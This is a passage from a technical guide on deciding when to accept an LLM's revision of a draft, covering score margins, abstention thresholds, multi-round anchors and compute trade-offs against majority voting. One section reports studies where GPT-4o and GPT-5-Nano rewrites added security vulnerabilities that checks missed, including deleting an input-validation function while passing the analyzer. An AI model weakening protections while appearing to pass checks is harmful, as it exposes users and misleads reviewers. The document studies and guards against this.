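| Generator | Decision | Better | Worse | Tied | Critic preference | Mean change in grade |
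|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Accepted | 99 | 33 | 26 | 70.9% | +0.228 |
| Qwen3-8B | Rejected | 132 | 123 | 54 | 51.5% | −0.171 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Accepted | 54 | 17 | 24 | 69.5% | +0.187 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Rejected | 143 | 129 | 103 | 51.9% | −0.036 |

The scorer separates better revisions from worse ones. If we count improvements as repairs and declines as harms, the scorer accepts 43% of repairs ($a$) and 21% of harms ($b$) for the smaller generator. It therefore blocks most of the harms but also more than half of the repairs.

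For the smaller generator, the scorer's choices raised the total grade by 36 points, while accepting every revision would have lowered it by about 17, because the revisions the scorer rejected included some large losses. Counting only how many answers improved or worsened would have favored always revising, which would have improved 231 answers and worsened 156, a net gain of 75. The scorer's choices improved 99 and worsened 33, a net gain of 66. Critic-7B has biases of its own, so a builder should also have people grade some of the pairs and record how much better or worse each revision is.

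## Set the rule for accepting a revision

The basic algorithm accepts any revision that scores higher than its draft, even by 0.01. Requiring a larger margin blocks more harms but also more repairs, so changing the margin moves $a$ and $b$ together. The best margin depends on how noisy the scores are, how often the refiner improves a draft, and how much worse a harm is than a missed repair.

### When the higher score is the wrong choice

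Suppose that each version has a true quality and that its score equals this quality plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ (here a number, not the logistic function of the Bradley-Terry formula). The two errors have a correlation $\rho$. It is usually positive, because the versions share text: a reward model that overrates the draft's opening paragraph will overrate the same paragraph in the revision. Shared errors cancel when we subtract one score from the other. The score difference $D = v(x,y_1) - v(x,y_0)$ therefore has an error variance of

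$$e^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

If the errors follow a normal distribution and the revision is truly better by $\Delta$, the revision gets the higher score with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. For $\Delta = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, this is 64% when the errors are independent and 79% when $\rho = 0.8$. Shared text thus makes up for some of the difficulty of judging two similar versions.

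These percentages measure how often a better revision scores higher than its draft. An acceptance rule depends on the probability that a higher-scoring revision is better, which also depends on how often the refiner improves drafts. If a refiner makes nearly every draft worse, most of the revisions that score higher do so because the reward model misjudged them, and taking the higher-scoring version can be worse than never revising.

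### How large the margin should be

To include the refiner's record, let the true differences between revisions and drafts follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. A negative $\mu$ means that revision lowers quality on average. After we observe a score difference $D$, our best estimate of the true difference is a weighted average of $D$ and $\mu$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true difference} \mid D] = \frac{\tau^2 D + e^2 \mu}{\tau^2 + e^2}.$$

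The noisier the scores, the more weight the refiner's record gets. Accepting the revision pays when this estimate is positive, so the rule is to accept when

$$D > -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{\tau^2}.$$

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) reach the same threshold for systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test set. They point out that taking the higher score is the best rule only if $\mu = 0$.

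With $\mu = -0.2$, $\tau = 1$ and $e^2 = 2$, the margin is 0.4. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, $e^2$ falls to 0.4 and the margin to 0.08. If the refiner helps on average, the margin should be negative. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $e^2 = 2$, the system should accept a revision that scores up to 1 point below its draft, because the refiner's record is better evidence than one noisy comparison.

The table shows the average gain in quality over keeping every draft, calculated from this model with $\tau = 1$ and $e^2 = 2$.

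| Average effect of revision ($\mu$) | Best margin | Always revise | Take the higher score | Use the best margin | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.00 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

In the middle row, the margin raises the gain only from 0.138 to 0.144, so a builder whose refiner roughly breaks even can pick the higher-scoring output and lose almost nothing. In the first row, picking the higher-scoring output does real damage, which the right margin prevents. But even an oracle would gain little from that refiner, so replacing it would help more than tuning the rule.

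A significance test is a poor substitute for this margin. A one-sided test at the 5% level would require a lead of $1.645 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.3$ regardless of the refiner's record. With the helpful refiner in the last row, that requirement lowers the gain from 0.56 to about 0.2. Using the test means treating the draft as the safe default, which makes sense only if accepting a worse revision does much more harm than rejecting a better one.

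The derivation assumes that qualities and scores are on the same scale, that the errors average zero, that all inputs share the same $\mu$, $\tau$ and $e$, and that the system makes only one decision. Most of these assumptions fail for real refiners. Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite instructions for classifying questions and solving math problems, and scored every rewrite on 600 further items. A few rewrites were disastrous, so the true effects had a long lower tail, and the normal model gave too much weight to measured gains.

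The refiner's rewrites also succeeded less often after the first round. On the question-classification task, 75% to 100% of first rewrites improved the one-sentence starting instruction. Across the tasks tested, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they replaced. A margin set from first-round results is therefore likely to be too low for the second round.

This margin is correct if the reward model's errors average zero. If the reward model overrates revisions by $c$ on average, for instance because they are longer, the margin rises by $c$.

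### Margins for answers that are right or wrong

When answers are simply right or wrong, the true difference can take only a few values, so the normal distribution doesn't fit. Say that a repair raises the score difference by $\delta$ on average, a harm lowers it by $\delta$, and the error variance is again $e^2$. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a revision with score difference $D$ is a repair instead of a harm:

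$$\frac{P(\text{repair} \mid D)}{P(\text{harm} \mid D)} = \frac{r}{h}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2\delta D}{e^2}\right).$$

If one harm costs as much as $\lambda$ repairs gain, the system should accept when these odds exceed $\lambda$, which means when

$$D > \frac{e^2}{2\delta}\,\ln\frac{\lambda h}{r}.$$

If $e^2 = 2$ and $\delta = 1$, the fraction in front equals 1. With these values, the repair and harm rates that Kashani Motlagh and colleagues measured with DPR give a margin of −1.1 when harms and repairs count equally ($\lambda = 1$) and almost exactly 0 when a harm counts three times as much. If refinement harms nine of a strong generator's outputs for every one it repairs, the margin needs to be 2.2 even at $\lambda = 1$.

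### Set the margin on labeled pairs

A builder can set the margin directly from the labeled sample used to measure the repair and harm rates, without estimating $\mu$, $\tau$, $\delta$ or $e$.

1. Compute the score difference for every repair and every harm in the sample.
2. For each candidate margin, count the repairs and harms that the rule would accept.
3. Subtract $\lambda$ times the accepted harms from the accepted repairs, and pick the margin with the highest result.
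4. Test that margin on pairs that played no part in choosing it.

Here is an invented sample of 1,000 pairs with 80 repairs and 60 harms:

| Margin | Repairs accepted | Harms accepted | Net value at λ = 1 | Net value at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always revise | 80 | 60 | 20 | −100 |
| −0.5 | 71 | 38 | 33 | −43 |
| 0 | 64 | 22 | 42 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 12 | 40 | 16 |
| 1.0 | 38 | 5 | 33 | 23 |
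| 1.5 | 22 | 2 | 20 | 16 |
| Always keep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taking the higher-scoring output is best when harms and repairs count equally. When a harm counts three times as much as a repair, that rule is slightly worse than never revising, and the best margin is 1.0. If the refiner is bad enough or $\lambda$ is high enough, never revising is best.

Step 4 matters because a rule can look better on the data used to select it than it will in use. In Zhang's study of self-correction, the policy chosen for each model and task (always keep, always revise or a gate) fell below the original accuracy in 10 of 82 cases. Label errors make this worse at high $\lambda$, where one mislabeled harm counts as much as several repairs, and harms were especially prone to such errors in Kashani Motlagh and colleagues' data. If the sample contains few harms, a margin is a safer choice when nearby values do almost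 as well than when they do much worse.

A new prompt for the refiner requires a new margin, because $r$ and $h$ can change even when the generator and its drafts stay the same. Zhang gave 11 models five refinement instructions while holding their first answers to yes-or-no questions fixed. Stronger instructions to switch answers added more harms than repairs, and a neutral instruction lost the least accuracy.

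Zhang's measure of value also subtracts a penalty for the compute used to produce a revision. That penalty should influence whether to call the refiner, but the margin shouldn't include it, because the system has already used the compute by the time it compares the two finished versions.

A pairwise judge that only names a winner gives no score difference, so the nearest equivalent to a margin is the number of votes the revision needs. A system might require the revision to win in both presentation orders, or to get four votes out of five when harms are serious. Developers can use the labeled pairs to set this number in the same way.

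### When neither version is good enough

The rules so far always return one of the two versions, even if both are bad. A score from a Bradley-Terry model can't show whether both are bad, because the score's zero point is arbitrary.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, fix the zero point by changing the question that labelers answer. Besides choosing between the outputs, a labeler can reject them all. With two versions, the probability that the labeler picks the revision is

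$$P(\text{revision}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{1 + e^{R_0} + e^{R_1}},$$

where $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the scores of the draft and the revision, $e$ is the base of the natural logarithm, and the 1 in the denominator belongs to the option of rejecting both. A positive score now means that a labeler would sooner accept the output than reject it. Because labelers judge each output against what its prompt requires, the standard can be strict for a factual question and loose for a poem.

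If the draft scores −1.2 and the revision −0.4, a labeler forced to choose would pick the revision 69% of the time. A labeler who could also reject both would do so 51% of the time and pick the revision only 34% of the time. A system that can abstain should do so here, by passing the question to a person or replying that it has no good answer.

Sampling more candidates makes it more likely that a bad one will score well by chance. In Rho and Lee's experiment, a small model continued movie reviews, and a continuation counted as acceptable if a sentiment classifier rated it positive. The number of unacceptable outputs that the reward model approved rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with best-of-32, although average quality also rose.

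They therefore raise the threshold as the number of candidates grows. Let $F(t)$ be the share of scores at or below $t$ on hard prompts, where good outputs are rare. The highest of $N$ independent scores is at or below $t$ with probability $F(t)^N$, so they choose the threshold $t_N$ that satisfies

$$F(t_N)^N = F(0).$$

Raising the threshold above zero can make the best of $N$ outputs pass only as often as a single output would at zero. Suppose 90% of scores on hard prompts are below zero. At a threshold of zero, one output passes 10% of the time, and the better of two independent outputs passes 19% of the time. Raising the threshold to the 94.9th percentile of scores, since $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$, lowers the pass rate for the better of two to 10%. A revision is not independent of its draft, so a builder should measure the pass rate on real pairs instead of using this formula.

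Drawing the 32 samples in two batches of 16, with a higher threshold after the second batch, cut wrong approvals from 210 to 63. Average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. With the threshold fixed at zero, stopping at the first acceptable batch made the system over 22% faster. The labels were simulated and the generator had only 270 million parameters, so the experiment demonstrates the method better than it predicts how much the method would help elsewhere.

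For a draft and a revision, an absolute threshold leads to this order of steps.

1. Score the draft, and return it if it clears the threshold for a first attempt.
2. Otherwise, call the refiner and score the revision.
3. Pick one version by the usual margin, and return it if it clears the threshold for two attempts.
4. Otherwise, abstain.

Stopping at step 1 saves the refiner call but gives up possible improvements to acceptable drafts. It also adds a chance of error. In the example with independent scores, a rule that stops when the draft scores above zero and otherwise uses the higher threshold approves an answer on 15% of hard prompts, instead of 10%.

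DSPy's *Output Refinement* documents two modules with built-in early stopping, BestOfN and Refine, from a programming framework for language models. Both make up to $N$ attempts and stop at the first one whose reward reaches a threshold. Refine also writes feedback after a failed attempt and passes it to the next. If no attempt reaches the threshold, BestOfN returns the highest-scoring one, so a program that should abstain in that case has to check the final score itself.

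When a reward model's scores have no meaningful zero, a builder can use labeled outputs to set the threshold. The threshold should be based on the probability that an output with a given score is correct. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) defines this probability separately for each prompt, but a builder can approximate it by grouping labeled outputs by score and finding the share that is correct in each group. The labeled outputs should be ones that the selection step returned, because picking the higher of two scores favors wrong outputs that happened to score high, which makes a score of 0.8 less reliable than it was for a single draft.

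*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) sets two thresholds. The system rejects responses below the lower one, accepts those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a trusted but costly checker, using its verdicts to adjust the thresholds. It also sends the checker some responses from above the upper threshold, because otherwise it couldn't detect that the threshold was too low and was letting wrong answers through.

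### Propose and accept over several rounds

When a system revises repeatedly, each accepted version becomes the draft for the next round, so accepting a worse revision also gives later rounds a worse starting point. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (Liu, Yu and He, 2026) describes such a system for Lean, a language in which a compiler checks mathematical proofs. A general model and a specialized prover each write a proof. If neither compiles, a judge picks the more promising one, and a refiner revises it using the compiler's errors. The revision replaces the current proof only if the judge rates it more likely to lead to a working proof. After a set number of consecutive rejections, the system starts again with new proofs.

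Even in searches that succeeded, the judge rejected about half of the revisions. Of the successes that came right after a comparison, 39.5% started from an older proof that the judge had just kept over its revision. Always accepting the latest revision would have discarded those older proofs.

The complete system's success rate was 12.8 percentage points higher than the average for its two models with 32 independent attempts each, and it made 21.9% fewer model calls. Replacing the judge with a random choice lowered the success rate only from 59.28% to 57.16% and slightly raised the cost, so much of the benefit must come from the compiler feedback, the second model and the restarts. The compiler also makes wrong acceptances less serious here, because a faulty proof can waste a search but can't pass the final check.

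The number of consecutive rejections allowed before a restart also mattered. On a validation set, the system solved 48% of theorems when it restarted after consecutive rejections had used a twelfth of the refinement budget, and 60% when it waited until they had used a quarter. Waiting until they had used half also gave 60% but took more calls.

A process reward model can support a looser rule when a system maintains many candidate solutions at once. Let $s$ be the current solution's score, combined over its steps, and $s'$ the revision's. The system accepts the revision with probability

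$$\min\!\left(1, \left(\frac{s'}{s}\right)^{1/T}\right).$$

The Metropolis rule, from random search, always accepts a revision that scores higher and sometimes accepts one that scores lower. At a temperature of $T = 0.8$, it accepts 70% of revisions that lower the score from 0.8 to 0.6, but only 7% of those that lower it from 0.8 to 0.1. This helps when a solution has to get worse before it can get better, as when the refiner has abandoned a flawed approach but hasn't finished the new one. The rule is unsuitable for the final choice because there is no later round to recover the loss.

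Pairwise judges bring a further problem, because their preferences can go in circles. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, give an example with three versions scored on three criteria:

| Version | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Suppose version B beats version A on two of three criteria, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two. A judge that picks the winner on most criteria would accept B over A, C over B and then A over C, and could repeat this cycle forever even if every verdict is correct. A rule that accepts a revision only when it scores higher than the current version's stored score can't return to an earlier version. With a pairwise judge, a limit on the number of rounds ends the loop, and comparing the final version with the original draft at least catches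 a result that the judge ranks below the original.

The margin formula is somewhat less useful over many rounds. Hu and Tang compared several rules, including the formula with values from a pilot run, and none reliably beat accepting whichever version scored higher. One possible reason is that a version that has survived a round probably got a lucky score on the test items. If the system reuses those items, later revisions have to beat that inflated score, which has the same effect as requiring a margin.

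### A higher score can hide a loss

A reward model usually reduces several qualities to one number, so a large gain in one can hide a loss in another. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite short programs ten times and counted vulnerabilities with a static analyzer, a tool that searches code for known dangerous patterns. In 43.7% of the sequences of rewrites, the last program had more vulnerabilities than the first. The figure was 52.8% when the prompts asked for new features and 28.6% when they asked for better security.

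A rule that rejects any revision that triggers a new analyzer warning can miss security losses. When Chen and colleagues tried this rule with GPT-5-Nano, the analyzer no longer found an increase in serious vulnerabilities, but a separate review by Claude Opus 4.5 found hidden security losses in 20.8% of the sequences, up from 12.5% without the rule. In one example, the model was asked to simplify the code and deleted the function that validated user input. The remaining database queries matched no dangerous pattern, so the analyzer raised no warning. Requiring only that the program pass its tests was no better, and 22.9% of the sequences had hidden losses.

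The framework in the paper accepts a revision only if it passes the tests, adds no serious warnings, stays within a size limit and keeps the code that protects the program, such as validation functions and permission checks. It also gives the refiner lessons from earlier rejections. Hidden losses fell to 2.1%, but with a rejection rate of 39%, and the system completed 77% of the requested changes. The exact rates are uncertain because the reviewer was itself a language model, but the deleted function shows why a requirement needs its own check.

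### TAME's margins and anchors

*TAME* turns this into a general rule for systems that keep revising a prompt, an answer or a set of instructions. The name stands for the rule's four parts: tolerance, anchor, margin and evaluation data. A revision has to pass two tests.

- Its average score over all categories must exceed the current version's by at least the margin.
- Its score in every category must be no more than the tolerance below an anchor.

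The anchor can be the current version's score in that category, the starting version's score, or the best score that any accepted version has reached. Hamm and Zhang call these the incumbent, start and record anchors.

Comparing each revision with the current version lets small losses add up. With two categories, a tolerance of 0.05 and a margin of 0.01, a revision that lowers the first category by 0.05 and raises the second by 0.07 passes both tests, because the average rises by 0.01. Fourteen such revisions in a row lower the first category by 0.70 and raise the average by 0.14. The start and record anchors would stop the sequence once the first category had lost 0.05. If the scores are noisy, the possible loss with these anchors is larger by twice the estimation error, but it doesn't grow with the number of revisions.

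To test the anchors, Hamm and Zhang had Qwen3-4B propose 50 edits per run to a system prompt for six categories of arithmetic and geometry problems. They counted a category as lost if its score ever fell more than 0.2 below its starting value.

| Acceptance rule | Average gain | Runs that lost a category |
|---|---|---|
| Higher average | 0.44 | 7 of 15 |
| Higher average by a margin | 0.40 | 6 of 15 |
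| Margin and incumbent anchor | 0.34 | 0 of 15 |
| Margin and start anchor | 0.37 | 0 of 15 |
| Margin and record anchor | 0.34 | 0 of 15 |

The two rules without an anchor lost a category in 13 of 30 runs combined, while the start and record anchors lost none in 30 runs. In one run, the first accepted edit cut the score for simple geometry from 0.29 to 0.08, while the average rose from 0.39 to 0.61. Later edits repaired every such loss, so a test of the final prompts would not have found them. But people using the system in the meantime would have got the bad versions.

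The incumbent anchor did just as well here, probably because these runs accepted only about four edits each. In simulations with 300 proposals and strong conflict between categories, the incumbent anchor lost a category in 20% to 58% of runs, while the other two anchors did so in under 1%. Hamm and Zhang chose the problems for their conflicts, so runs on a typical prompt would probably lose categories less often.

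A separate experiment tested the margin by starting from a prompt that was already good. Without a margin, the true average fell noticeably at some point in 7 of 10 runs, and 54 of the 120 accepted edits brought no improvement. A margin of one standard error of the measured gain prevented every such fall and reduced the gain only slightly, from 0.037 to 0.034. A margin of two standard errors was too strict and reduced the gain to 0.013.

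*ReForge* (He et al., 2026) uses a similar acceptance rule for software that chooses the quality of streamed video. A language model rewrites the software's rules whenever a new kind of network appears. The new rules take effect only if viewing quality rises by at least 0.01 on average and doesn't fall more than 0.01 below its previous best on any network. The tests use different random conditions from those the language model saw, so a revision can't pass by fitting the noise.

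### SAGE's paired test

An average can also hide losses on individual questions. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) check for these when an agent edits its own skill document, a file of instructions that it consults during tasks. They test the agent with the old and new documents on the same questions and count wins (repairs), which it answers correctly only with the new document, and losses (harms), which it answers correctly only with the old one.

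If a loss counts $\lambda$ times as much as a win, gains and losses balance when wins make up a share $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the questions on which the documents differ. SAGE accepts an edit only if the share of wins is significantly above this level in an exact binomial test and the edit causes failures on no more than a set fraction of previously solved questions. Otherwise, it keeps the old document.

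At $\lambda = 1$, five wins and three losses are weak evidence, since a fair coin would do at least as well 36% of the time. Eight wins and no losses would happen 0.4% of the time, so that edit passes at the 5% level. At $\lambda = 3$, the break-even share of wins is 75%, and an edit that only breaks even would win eight straight 10% of the time. An edit would need 11 wins without a loss to pass.

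SAGE broke fewer solved questions than a rule that accepts any higher average in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and tied in the other. With DeepSeek-V4 on a set of research-level mathematics questions, accepted edits broke 36.5% of solved questions under that rule and none under SAGE. Final scores rose in all 20 combinations, by 8.73 points on average. Comparing question by question added 6.20 of those points, and the full gate with its significance test added the rest.

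This conflicts with Hu and Tang, who found that stricter rules gave no reliable advantage when measured over whole runs. Their study deserves more weight on that question, because they fixed its design in advance and repeated each setting with eight random seeds, while Wang and colleagues report single scores without intervals. The tasks and refiners also differed, and SAGE helped most where edits broke the most questions. SAGE's test guarantees a limit on error only for a single comparison, but the system reuses the same questions for every edit. Its cap on losses is also relative to the current document, so losses can accumulate over successive edits, as they do with TAME's incumbent anchor.

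### What applies to one answer and one pair of scores

TAME and SAGE evaluate prompts and instructions that will serve many queries, so they can reduce noise by testing on more questions. A selection step for a single answer has only one score for the draft and one for the revision, and rescoring them with an ordinary reward model returns the same numbers with the same errors. The margin still applies, but it has to be set using earlier labeled pairs. It improves results over many queries but doesn't guarantee the right choice for any single one.

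The paired test isn't suitable for deciding whether to accept a single revision. One win and no losses would occur by chance half the time, so the test would reject every revision. It is useful for deciding whether to change the system, such as by adopting a new refiner or margin. A builder can run the new and current versions on the same labeled queries and count the queries that only one version gets right.

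With a single revision, it makes no difference whether the revision is compared with the current version, the starting version or the best version so far, because the draft is all three. The choice matters from the second round on, when each new revision should also be compared with the original draft on anything the answer must keep.

Category checks carry over well to answers with separate requirements, such as the unit tests of a program or the constraints on a travel plan. Each requirement scores 0 or 1. For these exact checks, Hamm and Zhang set the tolerance to zero and the margin to one requirement, so a revised program must pass every test the draft passed and at least one more. Where the requirements are only part of what matters, the system can first reject revisions that break a requirement and then apply the margin to the reward model's scores, so that a large gain in style can't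 make up for a missing permission check.

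## Divide the computing budget between revisions and new samples

An acceptance rule chooses between a draft and a revision that already exist. Before that, someone has to decide whether to generate the revision or use the same compute to sample more drafts. With more drafts, the system could return the one with the highest score or the most common answer (majority voting).

### What the same compute could buy

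With three revisions, Self-Refine makes seven model calls. Comparing its last revision with a single draft can overstate the benefit of refinement, because using the other six calls to generate new samples might also have improved the result. A fair comparison gives both methods the same budget.

The usual measure of what more samples could gain is coverage, the share of questions for which at least one output is right. It equals the accuracy of an oracle. If the generator answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent samples include a right answer is

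$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| $p$ | 1 sample | 3 samples | 7 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 87.5% | 99.2% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 27.1% | 52.2% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 63.4% |

Seven samples almost always include a right answer when $p$ is 0.5, but they do very little when it is 0.01.

Coverage depends on how $p$ varies between questions as well as on average accuracy. A second sample's repair rate is the average of $p(1-p)$ over all questions. If every question had $p = 0.5$, the rate would be 25%. If half the questions had $p = 0.9$ and half had $p = 0.1$, average accuracy would still be 50%, but the rate would be only 9%, because most of the wrong drafts would be on questions that the generator usually gets wrong.

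A revision adds more coverage than a fresh sample if its repair rate $r$ is higher. A critique and a revision take two calls, however, so together they have to repair more drafts than two fresh samples would. In the example with mixed questions, two fresh samples would repair the drafts for 13.5% of all questions. That is 27% of the wrong drafts, so the refiner would have to repair more than 27% of them.

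This comparison assumes an oracle, which would reject every harm. A real reward model accepts some harms, and a fresh sample harms as often as it repairs. Suppose the reward model accepts 80% of repairs and 40% of harms. A fresh sample with 9% repairs and 9% harms then gains 3.6 points, while a revision with 9% repairs and 2% harms gains 6.4. A refiner that rarely causes harms can therefore be more useful than its coverage alone would indicate, especially if the reward model is weak.

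### Repeated sampling at equal token cost

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared seven prompting methods with majority voting, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Mirzaei drew 16 independent solutions per question and used subsets of them to estimate the accuracy and token use of voting with fewer samples. Mirzaei then compared each method with voting at the number of tokens the method had generated. Because critiques are shorter than solutions, the seven calls of Self-Refine used about as many tokens as five samples on the 7B model.

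None of the 36 comparisons showed a method reliably better than voting. Ten showed one reliably worse, though only two of these remained significant after a correction for all 36 tests. These are the results for the 7B model:

| Method | GSM8K | Voting at the same cost | MATH-500 | Voting at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 88.7 | 92.3 | 66.7 | 73.0 |
| Forced Reflexion | 87.3 | 92.9 | 63.3 | 73.5 |
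| Best of eight, chosen by the model | 90.7 | 93.2 | 71.3 | 73.7 |

In Reflexion, a model judges its own answer and, if it finds the answer wrong, reflects on the mistake and tries again. The 1.5B model judged all its answers correct, so it never tried again. Mirzaei therefore added the forced version, which always makes three further attempts. A system that never revises can look efficient, so anyone who runs a refiner only when a check fails should record how often the check fails.

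Self-Refine lost to voting mostly because voting raised accuracy with the extra tokens, while Self-Refine usually did not. In five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, Self-Refine was exactly as accurate as a single solution, although it generated about five to six times as many tokens.

Mirzaei also tested selection separately, using the same eight samples and either letting the model pick one or taking the most common answer. Majority voting scored 5.3 to 17.3 points higher for the two smaller models, and a statistically insignificant 1.3 to 2.0 points higher for the 7B model. The gap narrowed mainly because the larger model agreed with the majority more often. When it disagreed and exactly one of the two answers was right, its pick was right only 20% of the time on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. These percentages come from few cases, and on the 109 MATH-500 questions that every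 method answered, the 7B model's choice beat voting by 2.7 points with equal compute.

The study provides little evidence about large models or open-ended writing, where there is often no common answer to count. It also didn't include a trained reward model, and its version of Self-Refine always returned the last revision. A good selector might have recovered some of the drafts that refinement made worse, but it would have had to gain several points just to match voting.

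### Revising until nothing changes

If a refiner returns its input unchanged, running it again with the same prompt and no randomness gives the same result. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) use this as a stopping rule in *Adaptive Replay Refinement*. Their system starts with four solutions, revises each until a revision changes nothing, and then uses the freed compute to generate a new solution. At the end, each chain of revisions counts as one vote.

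With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 49% of first revisions changed nothing. The system matched majority voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks when both used the same number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs), counting prompts and discarded work. On the other two, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025, voting scored up to 7.3 points higher. Voting had about six times as many votes because it used no computation on revisions.

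Most of the system's improvement came from the new solutions, which added 3.0 to 6.0 points, while revising the original four added at most 2.5. Stopping as soon as the final answer stayed the same, even if the wording changed, raised accuracy on OlympiadBench by another 2.2 points.

The net repair rate, $r - h$, predicted fairly well whether revision was worth the computation. Across combinations of model and benchmark, its correlation with the system's lead over voting was 0.76. The system beat voting by an average of 1.3 points where the rate was above 0.25%, and lost by 8.7 points where it was negative. In two cases with Gemma-4, revision gained 7.0 to 14.5 points by fixing the answer's format rather than the reasoning. Only about 40% of the original solutions put the final answer in the required box, compared with nearly all of the revisions. A better prompt or answer parser might have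 achieved the same gain with almost no extra computation.

Refinement was faster on one graphics processor, taking a median of 78.5 seconds per question on part of MATH500, while voting took 176.5 seconds to reach the same accuracy. But voting had to draw many of its samples one after another. When both methods had the same limit on sequential steps, they were equally accurate and voting used less than half the FLOPs that refinement did.

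### Newer reasoning models with every call priced

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, tested five inexpensive reasoning models and charged every call in dollars, including critiques and judgments. Only two of the models had enough room in their prompts for the critique and revision. These are the results for one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 60 competition mathematics problems, with Claude Opus 5.5 for comparison:

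| Procedure | Solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 46 | $0.051 |
| Critique and, if needed, one revision | 48 | $0.096 |
| Two answers | 47 | $0.098 |
| Three answers, majority vote | 50 | $0.144 |
| Three answers, chosen by the model | 52 | $0.176 |
| One answer from Claude Opus 5.5 | 57 | $0.103 |

Revision used about as much compute as sampling a second answer and solved one more problem. Of its two gains over a single answer, one came from a real repair and the other from replacing an empty output. The second answer had little chance to help because the system chose by vote and kept the first answer when the two tied. Choosing between them with a reward model could have made better use of the second answer.

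The last row shows why a stronger model is worth including in the comparison. At peak prices, Opus cost less than three answers from Flash and solved more problems. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, which are about half as high, voting and self-selection cost less than Opus but still solved fewer problems.

In programming, writing two programs and keeping the one that passed more of the examples published with the task worked better than revision. Over five models and 100 tasks, this gained 31 correct results and lost none. With Qwen3-Next, it raised solved tasks from 76 to 82, while revision left the total at 76. Revision cost less for that model, at 2.5 cents per task instead of 3.8.

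### Where refinement comes out ahead

In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) trained a verifier that accepts or rejects a solution and writes feedback for the next attempt. A model often misses the mistake in a plausible solution but can find it when it also sees the correct solution. They had the model write feedback while seeing the correct solution, and trained the verifier to give similar feedback without it.

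They tested Qwen3-8B on problems that it solved less than 20% of the time, including some it had failed in all 32 attempts. On the easier part of this set, accuracy after 20 rounds was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. When both methods produced the same number of solutions, refinement beat best-of-n for the original generator and for one trained to use the verifier's feedback, but did worse than best-of-n for a generator trained only to get its first attempt right. That last generator was stronger on its own but had not been trained to use feedback.

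Feedback helped more than just knowing that an answer was wrong. In one test, the researchers gave the system perfect verdicts and varied only the comments. Compared with a fixed sentence saying that the solution appeared to be incorrect, comments from the untrained verifier raised accuracy by 5.2 points, and comments from the trained verifier added another 3.2. This is good evidence that trained feedback helps on hard problems. It is weaker evidence about computing requirements, because the same number of solutions can take different numbers of tokens, and refinement prompts are longer.

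*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin et al., 2026) drew eight solutions per problem and put each through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction before a majority vote. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this method scored 47.2% on OlympiadBench, compared with 39.5% for voting over eight unrevised solutions and 41.0% for choosing among them with a reward model. But it took 104 generation calls per problem, while the other two methods took 8 each. The paper acknowledges that the comparison matched only the number of starting solutions.

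Its most striking result is that Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on MATH500 rose from 29.6% with the reward model to 58.0% with refinement. The 29.6% is suspiciously low, since the instruction-tuned version of the same model solved 47.3% of Mirzaei's sample in one attempt. Some of the gain may come from better-formatted answers.

The evidence from a larger model has a similar weakness, because the comparisons did not hold cost equal. In *ATLAS*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a fixed number of Self-Refine rounds beat reward-model reranking on all four benchmarks. The largest lead was 58% to 52% on HLE-Verified, a set of expert-level questions. The paper's own method draws fresh answers until a controlling model decides it has enough evidence. Averaged over two of the benchmarks, this method was cheaper and more accurate than fixed-round Self-Refine.

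### Why the studies disagree

How a study counts compute explains much of the disagreement. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* shares several researchers with *Refining Over Resampling* and used the same 7B generator and the same five benchmarks. When voting had as much compute as refinement, refinement's clear lead disappeared. The two papers use different refinement procedures, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but giving refinement 104 calls and voting only 8 could easily produce a lead by itself.

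The budget should also include the reward model's compute, which a count of written tokens alone would omit. *Refining Over Resampling* estimates compute as twice a model's parameter count for every token it reads or writes. By this estimate, scoring a solution with the paper's 32B reward model takes more than four times the compute of writing it with the 7B generator.

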